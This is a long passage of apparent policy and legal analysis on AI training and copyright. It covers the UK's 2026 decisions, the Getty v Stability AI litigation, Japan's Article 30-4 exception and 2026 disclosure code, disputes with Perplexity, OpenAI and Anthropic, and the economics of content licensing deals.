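The government published both documents on 18 March 2026. Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle as technology secretary, said that the government "no longer has a preferred option", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). The government also ruled out the broad exception for the time being and said it would not change the law until it was confident that a change would help both sides.

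Part of the government's explanation was that nobody could predict what an opt-out would do. If most rightsholders opted out, developers would have too little data to train a general model in Britain without licences, much as they do now. If few did, because opting out was difficult or they did not know about it, the result would resemble the broad exception, and rightsholders would be trying to sell licences for work that developers could use for free. An opt-out would be a compromise only if the number of rightsholders using it fell between these extremes, and the government had no evidence that it would.

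There was also little evidence on growth. The UK government's economic assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives no monetary costs or benefits for any option. Officials knew of no frontier models being trained in British data centres. They thought existing law effectively prevented it, but listed energy costs and a shortage of computing power as other possible reasons. About a third of British AI start-ups were reportedly considering leaving the country. More than 25% of the firms surveyed gave better funding or a larger market as the reason, and just over 10% mentioned regulation of any kind. Only about 1% of businesses said copyright-related legal risks were stopping or delaying their use of AI.

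Some of the surveys in the assessment came from interested parties. Microsoft commissioned one on how British firms use data mining, and CCIA, a technology trade body, commissioned another, which found that keeping the law unchanged would limit investment. Officials disclosed who had paid for the surveys and did not rely heavily on either.

The figures usually used to compare the two industries overlap. The government valued the creative industries at £146 billion in 2024 and the AI sector at £12 billion, but £62 billion of the creative total comes from software and computer services, which include much of the AI sector. Without that £62 billion, the creative industries would still be worth about seven times as much as the AI sector, though AI is growing much faster.

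The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) credits the rightsholders' well-coordinated campaign for the government's retreat from the opt-out. The case for their influence is strong, because they objected before ministers moved, the same government changed its position, and it gave the strength of the opposition as a reason. But the opt-out was also easy to abandon because it was a compromise that pleased hardly anyone. Even the largest developers, its natural supporters, mostly wanted something else. The rightsholders also did not get everything they wanted. The government declined to require licences in all cases, partly because it feared that developers would withdraw their models from Britain.

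Two alternatives remained. The more popular was a narrower exception for purposes such as scientific research or online safety, which would not cover a model that competes with the works it learned from. A drug company could use it to train a model on journal articles it had lawfully obtained, but the developer of a music generator could not use it to copy songs. The other, which India has been considering, was a broad exception with a compulsory payment. The government doubted that anyone could set a price that both sides thought fair.

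### Delay since March 2026

Ministers promised to review how creators can control the use of their work online, including what developers should disclose. Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asked for a legal duty to disclose training data and gathered more than 10,000 signatures, enough to oblige the government to reply. The government answered on 27 August 2026 that it was still considering what information would be useful to creators and what developers could reasonably provide. It repeated that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes would work.

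After the government reorganised its departments, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, on 13 October to ask which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked when the review would appear, what had happened to the government's planned summer consultation on digital replicas, and whether an interim report on labelling AI content would still come out in the autumn. Another question was what ministers were doing to support collective licensing, which British collecting societies have begun to offer. She requested a reply by 30 October.

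Delay favours rightsholders in law, because copying works in Britain to train a commercial model still needs a licence, but it has little practical effect on the largest developers, because they already train elsewhere. The Getty case shows how much the location of training matters.

### Why Getty dropped its claim over training

Getty, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023 over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Stability had trained it on parts of the LAION dataset, which the photographer Robert Kneschke also sued over in Hamburg. Getty said the dataset linked to millions of its photographs and that Stability had copied them without permission.

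Getty claimed that Stability had infringed copyright by copying photographs to train its model, by reproducing them in the model's output, and by supplying the finished model in Britain. It also claimed that Stability had infringed its database rights and its trade marks. The trade mark claim arose because early versions of the model sometimes drew an imitation of Getty's watermark on their pictures.

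British copyright law governs only copying done in the United Kingdom, so Getty's training claim needed evidence that some of the training or development had happened there. In December 2023 the judge, Joanna Smith, refused to dismiss the claim before trial because it was not clear enough where Stability had done the work. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty accepted that it had no such evidence and withdrew the claim, along with its database claim, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains. Getty also dropped its claim over the output after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced the pictures in question.

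The judge therefore did not rule on whether training an AI model on photographs in Britain would infringe copyright, so a developer that cites the case as approval for training is misreading it. Her December 2025 order records that Getty withdrew the claim at the very end and that the court did not decide it, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

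### Why the model was not an infringing copy

Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on an old rule against importing pirated goods. If a printer abroad copies a novel without permission, a British wholesaler can be liable for importing, selling or distributing the copies even though it copied nothing itself. The wholesaler is liable only if it knows, or has reason to believe, that the goods are "infringing copies". An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

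Getty applied that test to Stable Diffusion. It argued that training the model in Britain would have infringed copyright, because Stability would have copied Getty's photographs without permission, and that the finished model was therefore an infringing copy wherever it was trained.

Smith gave her judgment on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an "article" need not be a physical object, so a model that people download could count as one. But she held that an infringing copy must itself be a copy, and that although training on the photographs had changed the model's weights, the weights had never stored or contained copies of them. Adde treats this finding as decisive in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026).

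The finding about the weights was a finding of fact about one model, based on the evidence in one trial. It conflicts less with the Munich ruling against OpenAI a week later than the headlines suggested, because GEMA had proof of memorisation and Getty did not. The UK government acknowledged that an English court might reach a different result if a rightsholder could show that a model contained its work. Publishers think they can show this, and the Publishers Association pointed officials to evidence of a model reproducing passages of a Harry Potter novel word for word.

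Getty's trade mark claims succeeded in small part, and only for old versions of Stable Diffusion, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Smith refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings in Getty's favour.

### What the Court of Appeal has to decide

Smith allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She wrote that the question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models and intangible articles such as software", as Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette. Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Appeal judges in England often take weeks or months to decide.

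Getty argues that an infringing copy need not contain a copy of anything. The best support for this is the hypothetical test, which concerns how the article was made. The test also has a sensible purpose, since Parliament did not want people to escape British copyright by copying abroad and importing the results. Stability's customers benefited from copying that would have needed a licence in Britain.

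The difficulty is that this reading would cover much more than AI models. A historian in Boston might photocopy an entire book without permission, take notes from it, and write a study that does not quote a word. If any unlawful copying in the course of making an article is enough, a British bookshop that knew about the photocopying could be liable for selling the study, which contains none of the original author's expression. Getty would need a principle that distinguishes the study from the model. It could argue that training copies the works as an integral part of making the model, whereas the historian could have taken the same notes in a library, but the word "copy" in the statute does not make that distinction.

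A win for Getty would have a large effect, especially on companies that publish their models' weights, as Stability did, because people in Britain download the model itself. A company that keeps its weights on American servers and sells access over the internet could argue that it never imports anything. Getty would also have to show that the importer knew or should have known that the model was an infringing copy, which is easier to show against the company that trained it than against a small British firm that builds on it.

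Either way, the court will not decide whether training AI models in Britain is lawful, because Getty dropped that claim. Getty has also sued Stability in the United States, where the legal question is fair use.

### Why developers can threaten to train elsewhere

The chatbot company that wants to train on *The Big Sleep*, which is under copyright in Britain until the end of 2029, needs a licence to copy the novel onto a server in Leeds. If it uses a server in Texas instead, British law does not apply to the copying, and the company relies on fair use. On Smith's reading, it can then bring the finished model to Leeds and sell it there, unless the model has memorised the novel.

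Refusing an exception does not stop developers from training on British books, because they can move the copying to another country. This gives them a strong argument against a strict law. The Startup Coalition told officials that models would learn from British data whether or not rightsholders opted out, and that "the UK will not see the economic upside". Large developers told the government that they already train their foundation models outside Britain, usually in the United States.

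But the threat to leave was weak, because Britain has no known frontier training to lose. OpenAI was offering something it might do in future in return for a change in the law now. The government doubted that it would gain much. It wrote that an exception might not decide where many firms trained, and that firms already based abroad might see little reason to move. An American developer would still have fair use and its existing data centres at home. If American courts rejected fair use, however, a permissive British law would become valuable, and some of the training might come to Britain.

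The kind of data centre a company promises also matters. Training a model requires copies of the works, but running a finished one does not, apart from the documents it retrieves to answer questions. A company can therefore build large data centres in Britain to serve British customers without a training exception. Politicians may be given an investment total in billions without being told how much of it depends on copyright.

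AI developers can make this argument in any country, because they can nearly always name another with more permissive rules. OpenAI told the US government that the United States would fall behind China without fair use, and told the UK government that investment goes to countries with laws like America's. Such comparisons can make each government feel that its own rules are unusually strict.

A government's best answer to developers who threaten to train elsewhere is to regulate the sale of models instead of the copying, as the EU tried to do in the AI Act. To avoid the rules, a developer would then have to stop selling there and lose customers. Britain considered this as part of the option to require licences in all cases, but decided against it. Officials noted that Meta had cancelled the release of a Llama model in the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation, although they had not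 seen companies withdraw models over the AI Act's transparency rules. Britain has about 70 million people and the EU about 450 million, so a company would give up much less by leaving Britain.

The government left the status of foreign-trained models to the courts, so the Court of Appeal could give rightsholders part of what ministers declined to give them. If it does, developers will have a strong reason to ask Parliament to reverse the ruling, and they will probably repeat their earlier promises and threats.

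Small British companies cannot so easily threaten to train their models abroad. Many take an existing model and train it further on specialist data, and they may not have the money or legal advice to do that in another country. The law that ministers left in place therefore burdens them more than it does larger developers, who have more influence over it.

### Australia

The Australian government ruled out a TDM exception in October 2025, but by the following autumn it was considering other ways to let developers train on Australian works. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in July 2026 AI companies including Anthropic were linking billions of dollars of investment in data centres to a copyright carve-out. That month the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that artists must control both the use and the price of their work, and that "Anything less, is theft",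 words the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) quoted back to him in a November letter. Leaked proposals appeared in the press in September, and on 20 October International Business Times UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported that leaked slides showed officials testing an opt-out. Other ideas included a safe harbour for developers that paid into a fund or signed a set number of licences, and a scheme that would let a collecting society license the works of people who had never joined it. An international group of rightsholders told Albanese in a letter published by the News/Media Alliance (2026) that these amounted to a broad exception "in all but name". All 23 members of Britain's Creators' Rights Alliance, which had fought the British opt-out, also wrote to oppose the Australian one, the alliance announced in *Alliance members write joint letter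 to the Australian Government* (2026). By early November the Australian government had not published a draft law.

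## Japan's exception for AI training

OpenAI and Anthropic asked the British government for a copyright exception for data mining that covers companies and has no opt-out. Japan has had one since 2009, and its parliament widened it in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. No chatbot company lobbied for it, and Japan's experience shows how much business such a rule attracts. Since 2025, Japanese newspapers, manga publishers and animation studios have pushed back with lawsuits and letters of protest, but they have not got the exception changed.

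### What Article 30-4 permits

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets people use a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" if their purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it nor to let someone else enjoy them (English translation by the Copyright Research and Information Center, CRIC 2026). One of the article's three examples, data analysis, describes AI training fairly well. It means extracting, comparing or classifying the words, sounds or images in a large number of works.

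AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection* explains "enjoyment" in Japan's exception as satisfying an intellectual or emotional desire by reading, watching or listening to the work. Someone who downloads *The Big Sleep* for the plot enjoys it in this sense, but an engineer doesn't enjoy it by copying the file so that a program can learn which words tend to follow others. The reasoning is close to the American argument from non-expressive use, which developers have to persuade a judge to accept, whereas Japan's parliament put it in a statute.

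This also explains why rightsholders cannot opt out. The EU lets rightsholders control mining if they reserve that right in time. In the Japanese view, copyright pays authors when people enjoy their expression. Copying that does not lead to anyone enjoying it normally loses authors no income, so they have no claim to reserve.

| | UK exception | EU Article 4 | Japan's Article 30-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
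| Covers commercial mining | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rightsholders can opt out | No | Yes | No |
| Miner needs lawful access | Yes | Yes | No |

The exception also covers an unusually broad range of acts. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), it can extend to adapting works and supplying them to third parties, so one company could compile a dataset for another to train on.

The main limit on the exception is that it does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", considering the nature and purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use. The standard example is copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. If a newspaper offers developers a licensed archive for machine learning, a developer that copies the archive without paying deprives the newspaper of a sale.

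### Who asked for it

Tatsuhiro Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University, helped to write the government's guidance on AI. In *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*, he calls the 2009 provision the world's first text and data mining exception. His earlier article, *The Flexible Copyright Exception for ‘Non-Enjoyment’ Purposes*, traces the 2018 version to a different debate, which began in 2007, over whether Japan needed a general copyright exception.

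Japanese copyright law listed permitted acts one by one, so a company with a new kind of service might have to wait for parliament to add an exception. Businesses wanted a more flexible rule, but rightsholders' groups feared it would encourage copying and leave it to them to sue. In 2012 parliament added only a few narrow exceptions.

The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which administers copyright, tried again in 2015 by asking companies and the public which useful services the law was blocking. The government wanted Japanese companies to catch up in data analysis and AI. But a survey for the Agency's advisers found that many companies preferred a clear rule to a flexible one because they were wary of lawsuits. The 2018 article is a compromise that states a general principle and then gives specific examples.

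Lawmakers therefore knew about machine learning but were not thinking of chatbots. The law firm Kangxin notes that people at the time saw AI training as serving internet search and similar services. European rightsholders complain that the EU's 2019 directive was written without chatbots in mind, and their complaint applies at least as well to Japan.

OpenAI was a small research group in 2018 and did not open an office in Japan until six years later, so its requests cannot explain the exception. Japan's case weakens the inference that developer-friendly rules elsewhere must result from lobbying by AI companies, since ordinary industrial policy can produce them too.

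Ueno has urged Japan to make use of the exception since 2016, and in 2017 he called the country a "machine-learning paradise". WIPR's *Is Japan Still A Machine Learning Paradise* credits the phrase to Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, but Ueno used it first. In April 2023 the education minister, Keiko Nagaoka, told parliament that the law allowed data analysis even for profit and even from illegal copies. Some foreign commentators concluded that Japan had given up on copyright for AI. Hugh Stephens Blog's *Japan's Text and Data Mining (TDM) Copyright Exception for AI Training* (2024) calls that conclusion misinformation.

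### The 2024 guidance

An expert subcommittee advising the Agency met seven times between July 2023 and February 2024 to clear up the confusion. It received 24,938 public comments, only 73 of them from organisations. On 15 March 2024 it published its *General Understanding on AI and Copyright*, which courts do not have to follow.

The subcommittee's most important point was that a developer can make one copy for two purposes. If developers copy works for analysis but also want people to enjoy the expression in them, the exception does not apply. How this rule works depends on what they are building.

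**General pre-training.** Suppose a company in Tokyo copies ten billion web pages, including many novels and news articles, to train a general language model. Because it copies them to extract patterns, it needs no permission and owes no fee. The subcommittee added something like a partial opt-out. If a site blocks AI crawlers and its owner seems likely to sell the content as a database for analysis, a developer that bypasses the block may fall under the proviso.

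The model may later repeat part of an article. The subcommittee wrote that this alone does not ordinarily show that the developer trained for enjoyment, but that it may be evidence if it happens "remarkably frequently". The December 2023 draft did not include the word "remarkably". Ueno, a legal scholar and member of the subcommittee, objected that companies might think they had to prevent every frequent repetition or lose the exception. The subcommittee then added the word, which helped developers.

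The Munich court ruled that the German exception did not cover the lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. Under the Japanese guidance, the songwriters would probably have to sue over the chatbot's output instead of the memorisation.

Using pirated sources for training is less of a legal problem in Japan than in the United States, because Article 30-4 does not require lawful access. The subcommittee nevertheless wanted developers to avoid sites they know to be pirate sites, and warned that those who use them may be more likely to be held responsible for infringing output. The exception also would not cover everything Anthropic did with its pirated library, because keeping books for purposes other than analysis needs a different justification.

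Suppose someone further trains an image generator with public weights on fifty drawings by Akira Toriyama, who created *Dragon Ball*. If the aim is to make it draw his characters, the exception does not apply and the person needs permission. Further training on so few pictures may fall outside the exception even without that aim.

If the person wants only new characters in a similar style, the answer is less clear. The subcommittee took the conventional view that even large numbers of similar works do not cause unreasonable harm if they share only style or ideas with the originals. Ueno reports that some commentators disagree, because training aimed at one creator could damage that creator's future sales. Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed in the same way about market dilution, and the subcommittee's view is closer to Alsup's.

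Style and expression may be hard to separate in practice. The subcommittee noted that a small set of works by one creator may share creative expression as well as style. Fifty drawings of the same boy with the same spiky hair, for example, would clearly share both. Material from AXIES, a Japanese association for university computing, lists training on a particular creator's works to generate that creator's expression among the uses that need permission.

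The Agency followed up with a practical checklist on 31 July 2024, according to K&L Gates' *Japanese Government Published Checklist and Guidance Related to AI and Copyrights*.

### What Japan got in return

American developers have come to Japan mainly to sell their products. Sam Altman met the prime minister, Fumio Kishida, in April 2023 and said afterwards that they had discussed AI's benefits and how to reduce its harms. He also made several offers to lawmakers from the governing party, including to give Japanese data more weight in OpenAI's models and to open an office in the country. OpenAI opened its Tokyo office, its first in Asia, in April 2024 and announced a version of GPT-4 tuned for Japanese. Anthropic opened a Tokyo office in October 2025, when Dario Amodei met the new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi.

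None of the companies publicly gave copyright as the reason for these visits. Japan is a large economy with many potential customers, which is reason enough to open an office there. No American frontier developer is publicly known to have moved the training of its main models to Japan, although Japanese law is in some ways more permissive than fair use.

Investment in data centres also gives no support to the idea that companies invest where copyright law suits them best. In April 2024 Microsoft promised to spend $2.9 billion in Japan over two years. The following year it promised to spend £22 billion by 2028 in Britain, which has no copyright exception for commercial AI training. The comparison is rough because the two promises came at different stages of the AI boom.

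The exception has been more useful to Japanese developers than to American ones. NTT, SoftBank and Preferred Networks have all trained language models in Japan without having to license every text or build a system to track opt-outs. American companies rely on fair use at home, but if the higher courts reject it, Japan already has the kind of exception OpenAI asked Britain to create.

### The newspapers against Perplexity

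Japanese newspapers have sued over chatbot answers, for which the law is less favourable to AI companies than it is for training. The *Yomiuri Shimbun* sued Perplexity, an American company whose chatbot uses web pages to answer questions, in the Tokyo District Court on 7 August 2025. The *Yomiuri* claimed about ¥2.17 billion for nearly 120,000 articles, or roughly ¥18,000 ($120) each. The *Nikkei* and the *Asahi Shimbun* sued together on 26 August and asked for ¥2.2 billion each. They complained that Perplexity had ignored their robots.txt files and had attributed false information to them.

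The main defence for a service like this is Article 47-5, which lets search and data analysis services show a small part of a work alongside their results. Ueno gives the example of a plagiarism checker that displays the passages it has matched. The subcommittee thought that retrieval-augmented generation might also qualify, but the portion shown must be minor and incidental to the service.

The newspapers can argue that Perplexity's answer is the service, so nothing in it is incidental. Perplexity could respond that an answer that reports the facts in new words reproduces nothing, much as Google argued in the *Like Company* case. The newspapers' complaint about robots.txt may also matter more here than in a case about training. The regulations under Article 47-5 require search services to respect a site's refusal, but Japan has no such opt-out for training.

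### The protest over Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, on 30 September 2025. Users soon filled its app with clips of Pokémon and other Japanese characters. OpenAI had expected rightsholders to opt out if they objected, but on 3 October Altman promised them more control over how people could use their characters. A week later the minister for intellectual property, Minoru Kiuchi, announced that the government had asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright, and called manga and anime irreplaceable treasures.

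On 27 October CODA, an anti-piracy association whose members include Bandai Namco, Studio Ghibli and Sony's Aniplex, asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission. It also argued that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance, so nobody can avoid liability by offering an opt-out afterwards. Four days later, associations of manga artists and animation studios issued a joint statement with 17 publishers, asking developers to get permission for both training and output, disclose their training data, and pay.

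CODA's complaint about output was well founded, since a video of Pikachu plainly uses someone's character. Its demand about training has a weaker legal basis, because Article 30-4 normally allows training without permission. CODA's best argument would be that the model produces protected characters so often that OpenAI must have meant people to enjoy them. OpenAI would probably reply that it trained the model in the United States, where Japanese law does not apply.

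OpenAI changed course before CODA wrote to it, and it was also under pressure from Hollywood, so the Japanese companies deserve little credit for Altman's promise. But they helped put the subject on the government's agenda.

### The 2026 code

The government responded with a code of conduct for companies that offer generative AI in Japan, including foreign ones. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*, a Kyodo news agency report, describes the draft that an expert panel largely approved in August 2026. The draft is based on an AI law that parliament passed in 2025. The code is voluntary, but the government will ask companies that do not follow it to explain why.

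| Who gets the information | What the company should disclose |
|---|---|
| The public | An outline of its crawlers, on its website |
| A rightsholder who asks, for example when preparing to sue over a similar image | Whether the training data includes the work |
| A user who asks about something they have generated | Whether the training data includes similar works |

The draft also asked companies not to collect data from pirate sites. It would not require them to reveal trade secrets or information that could compromise security, because the drafters did not want to make companies too cautious.

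The government had adopted the code by 1 September, when *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) summarised a report in the *Nikkei*. The code kept the draft's main terms, including the exemption for trade secrets and the absence of penalties. The government planned to start accepting companies' responses in the autumn and to publish the names of those that comply, with links to their disclosures. Amber V found that many Japanese internet users doubted that large foreign companies would take part.

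The exemption covers much of what developers want to protect. AI Progress had asked the US government for similar protection. The Japanese code also lets companies decide what counts as a trade secret, at least until someone takes them to court. The EU, by comparison, can fine a company that publishes no summary of its training data.

The disclosures could still matter, even though training is usually lawful. To win a case over AI output in Japan, a rightsholder has to prove that the output is similar to the work and depends on it. Ueno explains that courts can generally presume dependence if the model trained on the work, even if the user had never heard of it. So if a developer confirms that a manga was in its training data, the publisher can usually establish one of the two things it has to prove. Developers therefore have a strong incentive not to answer, and if they don't, they risk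 only having to explain themselves.

### The books that Nippan sold to Anthropic

Publishers next found that a subsidiary of Nippan Group Holdings had sold their books to Anthropic from December 2024 to December 2025. Japanese publishers rely on wholesalers to deliver books to shops, and Nippan owns one of the two largest. When these sales took place, Anthropic was already buying printed books in bulk to scan, the practice that Judge Alsup held to be fair use.

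The sales came to light through court filings in the American authors' lawsuit, which showed that Anthropic had discussed bulk purchases with "Nippan Japan". The magazine *Nikkei Business* reported this on 4 September 2026. The Japan Book Publishers Association wrote to Nippan on 17 September to ask whether its members' titles were among the books, and how the wholesaler justified selling large quantities abroad without asking the publishers.

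Nippan confirmed the sales but denied knowing that the books were for training AI, according to an unnamed industry source in Japan Today's *Japan book wholesaler admits selling books to Anthropic*. The denial is hard to assess without the contract. Libraries and foreign booksellers might also order Japanese books in bulk, but Nippan should at least have wondered why Anthropic wanted them.

Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Verleger fordern Buchgroßhändler zum Stopp der Verkäufe an Anthropic auf*, reported on 8 October that Japanese publishers had called on the book wholesaler Nippan to stop selling to Anthropic. The headline of FACTA's *講談社「野間社長」大激怒／アンソロピックに横流し大量販売／浮利を追う日販GHDが「墓穴」* (2026) describes the president of Kodansha, one of Japan's largest publishers, as furious. Nariai (2026), in *【続報】日販GHD 取引倫理審査委員会を設置 アンソロピックへの書籍大量販売問題受け*, reported for the trade paper Bunka News that Nippan had opened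 an inquiry desk for publishers and in October set up a committee to review the ethics of its transactions.

The association, which represents about 380 publishers, wrote again on 24 November. Entangled Text's *380-publisher Japanese group presses Nippan over out-of-print books sold to Anthropic* (2026) reports that the association asked Nippan to find out from Anthropic whether it had trained on the books, and to open an inquiry desk for authors as well. Nippan had said it shipped everything on a list Anthropic supplied. Publishers then found many out-of-print and out-of-stock titles among the books, and the *Yomiuri* put the total in the tens of thousands.

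The publisher of an out-of-print book may no longer hold any rights in it, so the author may be the only person entitled to complain. That is a good reason to have a desk for authors. Publishers usually pay Japanese authors royalties when they print or sell a book, so the authors get nothing extra when a wholesaler sells an old copy to a developer.

The publishers' source told Kyodo that a seller must have permission from authors and publishers before supplying books for AI training. The industry wants this, but copyright law probably does not require it, because publishers generally cannot use copyright to control the resale of a book they have already sold. Anthropic can cite Alsup's ruling if it scanned the books in the United States, or Article 30-4 if it scanned them in Japan.

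Publishers have more power over their own business partners. They could refuse to supply a wholesaler that sells to developers, but there are only two large wholesalers, so this would be costly for both sides. Wholesalers also have a reason to welcome bulk buyers, since sales of printed books and magazines were 10.8% lower in October 2026 than a year earlier, according to a report listed in Furuhata (2026), *出版業界ニュースまとめ#2026/11/26*.

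On 1 October the association also published new model contracts between authors and publishers, with clauses on AI. These could make it clearer who is entitled to sell a licence to AI developers, though they do not bind the developers. Meta had said that uncertainty about who could sell licences was one reason its attempts to license books failed.

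## The price and supply of training data

Meta tried to buy licences for books in 2023, found that publishers generally had no right to sell them, and trained on pirated copies instead. Developers have since agreed to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for content, most of it news. A growing share of the deals covers live access to articles for answering questions. Developers want this access partly to reduce legal risk, because two American judges have held that training on books was fair use, while the law on retrieval is much less settled. They also want it for commercial reasons, since a chatbot has to retrieve a source to report today's news.

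### What the money buys

Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) lists about forty agreements between AI companies and publishers or picture agencies. Few companies disclose the price. The table covers the main deals for which Press Gazette or *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) gives a sum or clear terms.

| Buyer and date | Seller | Reported sum | Term | What it covers |
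|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Shutterstock | Undisclosed | 6 years | Training on images, video and music |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Associated Press (AP) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Training on the archive back to 1985 |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Axel Springer | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Training; summaries, including of paywalled articles |
| Google, February 2024 | Reddit | About $60m a year | Undisclosed | Training |
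| Microsoft, May 2024 | Informa | Over $10m, then three annual payments | About 4 years | Data to improve AI systems |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | News Corp | Over $250m in total | 5 years | Use in models; summaries |
| Perplexity, May 2025 | *Le Monde* | Undisclosed | Several years | Retrieval and display, no training |
| Amazon, May 2025 | *The New York Times* | $20m–25m a year | Undisclosed | Training; summaries and short excerpts |
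| Microsoft, November 2025 | People Inc | Pay per use | Undisclosed | Retrieval |
| Meta, December 2025 | People Inc | Flat fee, undisclosed | Several years | Full access |
| Meta, March 2026 | News Corp | Up to $50m a year | 3 years | Use in Meta's AI products |

Rob Kelly has logged public AI content licensing deals since January 2023. His *AI Content Licensing Deals* (Media and the Machine, 2026) counts two deals offering attribution or live access in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and projects 34 for 2026. In September he told The Media Copilot, for *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), that training was the emphasis in 40% to 50% of deals. In 2024 the vast majority of deals had included training.

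The shift may be smaller than those figures suggest, because a deal can cover both uses, and a use can be "included" in a deal without being "the emphasis". Kelly also sees only the deals that companies announce. A former Meta negotiator told him there could be 50 to 100 private deals for each public one. A developer that argues in court that training needs no licence has a good reason to keep a training licence private, since rightsholders would cite it as evidence of a market.

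The price of training data depends heavily on the seller. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year, while News Corp got about $50 million. Future, a British magazine publisher, described its OpenAI deal as "not financially material". According to the Reuters Institute, OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, which leaves the others with little to bargain over.

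People Inc, an American magazine company, sells AI developers access to its articles in two ways. Meta pays a flat fee for everything, while Microsoft pays each time its assistant uses an article. People Inc's innovation chief, Jon Roberts, said in Digiday's *People Inc.’s Jon Roberts on the AI licensing boom* that the flat deals include "some amount of training". Developers need to train on an archive only occasionally but need the news every day. In The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a co-founder of a licensing company doubted that the deals of the previous two years would become recurring income, because developers had paid for them out of strategic budgets and investors' money.

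Legal pressure clearly produced some deals. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* sued OpenAI in August 2025 and settled the following year in return for a commercial agreement. Other deals have a simpler explanation. Anthropic's first paid agreement with a news publisher, AP, came in November 2026, and *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) connects it to election night. Existing training data could not have included the election results.

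Reddit's data deals are worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but they are not really copyright licences, because Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts and Reddit could never sue a developer for infringing it. As Sag (2025) points out in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, the buyers get a reliable feed and avoid a possible claim for breach of the site's terms. Reddit's income from these deals is not guaranteed to grow, and its shares fell 21% on 31 July 2026 after it announced no new data deal, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

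### Can licences supply a whole model?

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Sag and Peter Yu calculated that *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write that much. The newspaper says it owns more than 10 million registered works (Rijo 2026, *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers*). If they average 1,000 tokens each, they total 10 billion tokens, or about 0.07% of Llama 3's training data.

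The rest of the training data belongs to an enormous number of people, most of whom have never offered anyone a licence. Sag argues that any one work adds almost nothing to a model, so negotiating a licence for it costs more than the work is worth. A developer can usefully negotiate only with the few companies that control large collections, such as Condé Nast.

A collective licensing society could sell AI developers blanket licences for training data, but Sag expects that it would have to split its income equally, because nobody can reliably trace which documents shaped a chatbot's answer. He also expects that almost nobody except the large rightsholders would receive a payment. ASCAP, an American society of composers and music publishers, sells blanket licences to perform millions of songs and has data on what gets played. It pays nothing to members who have earned less than $1 if they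 are paid by direct deposit, or less than $100 if they are paid by cheque.

To get a rough sense of the size of the problem, suppose that developers paid $1 billion a year into a fund that divided the money by token across a dataset as large as Llama 3's.

| Work | Length in tokens | Annual payment |
|---|---|---|
| A comment on a forum | 50 | A third of a cent |
| A news article | 1,000 | 7 cents |
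| A novel | 100,000 | $6.67 |
| The *Times* archive, as estimated above | 10 billion | $667,000 |

The novelist's $6.67 would clear ASCAP's one-dollar minimum, so Sag overstates the case a little, but it would not pay for much writing. Amazon pays the *Times* at least $20 million a year, thirty times what the paper would get from this fund (bottom row). Developers are clearly paying for something other than the quantity of text, perhaps quality, freshness or protection from a lawsuit.

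### The rightsholders' reply

Stratton (2025) argues in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* that developers put speed to market ahead of complying with copyright law, and now claim that licensing was impossible. Rightsholders add that nobody will build a licensing market while developers can use works for free. If courts required a licence, companies would have a reason to register works, pool them and set prices. The photocopying clearing house in the *Texaco* case, which publishers set up in the late 1970s, is a good precedent.

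That process has started for retrieval. In November 2026, Yahoo became the first licensee of one collective licensing scheme for AI (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model*). The payments depend on how much an AI product uses an article, whether it retrieves or displays the text, and whether it credits the publisher. By October, more than 40 publishers, including *The New York Times* and *The Economist*, had joined SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*).

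This is a decent answer to Sag on retrieval, because software can log every article it fetches, but not on training, where no such log exists. Sag accepts that the case for licensing is plausible when chatbots quote or closely paraphrase what they retrieve.

Whether developers can license training data at scale probably depends on the type of work. Anthropic's settlement with authors is evidence that they can for books, since rightsholders claimed most of the listed works, but the list covered only registered books with standard identifiers. Nothing similar exists for blog posts, product reviews and forum arguments, which make up much of the web.

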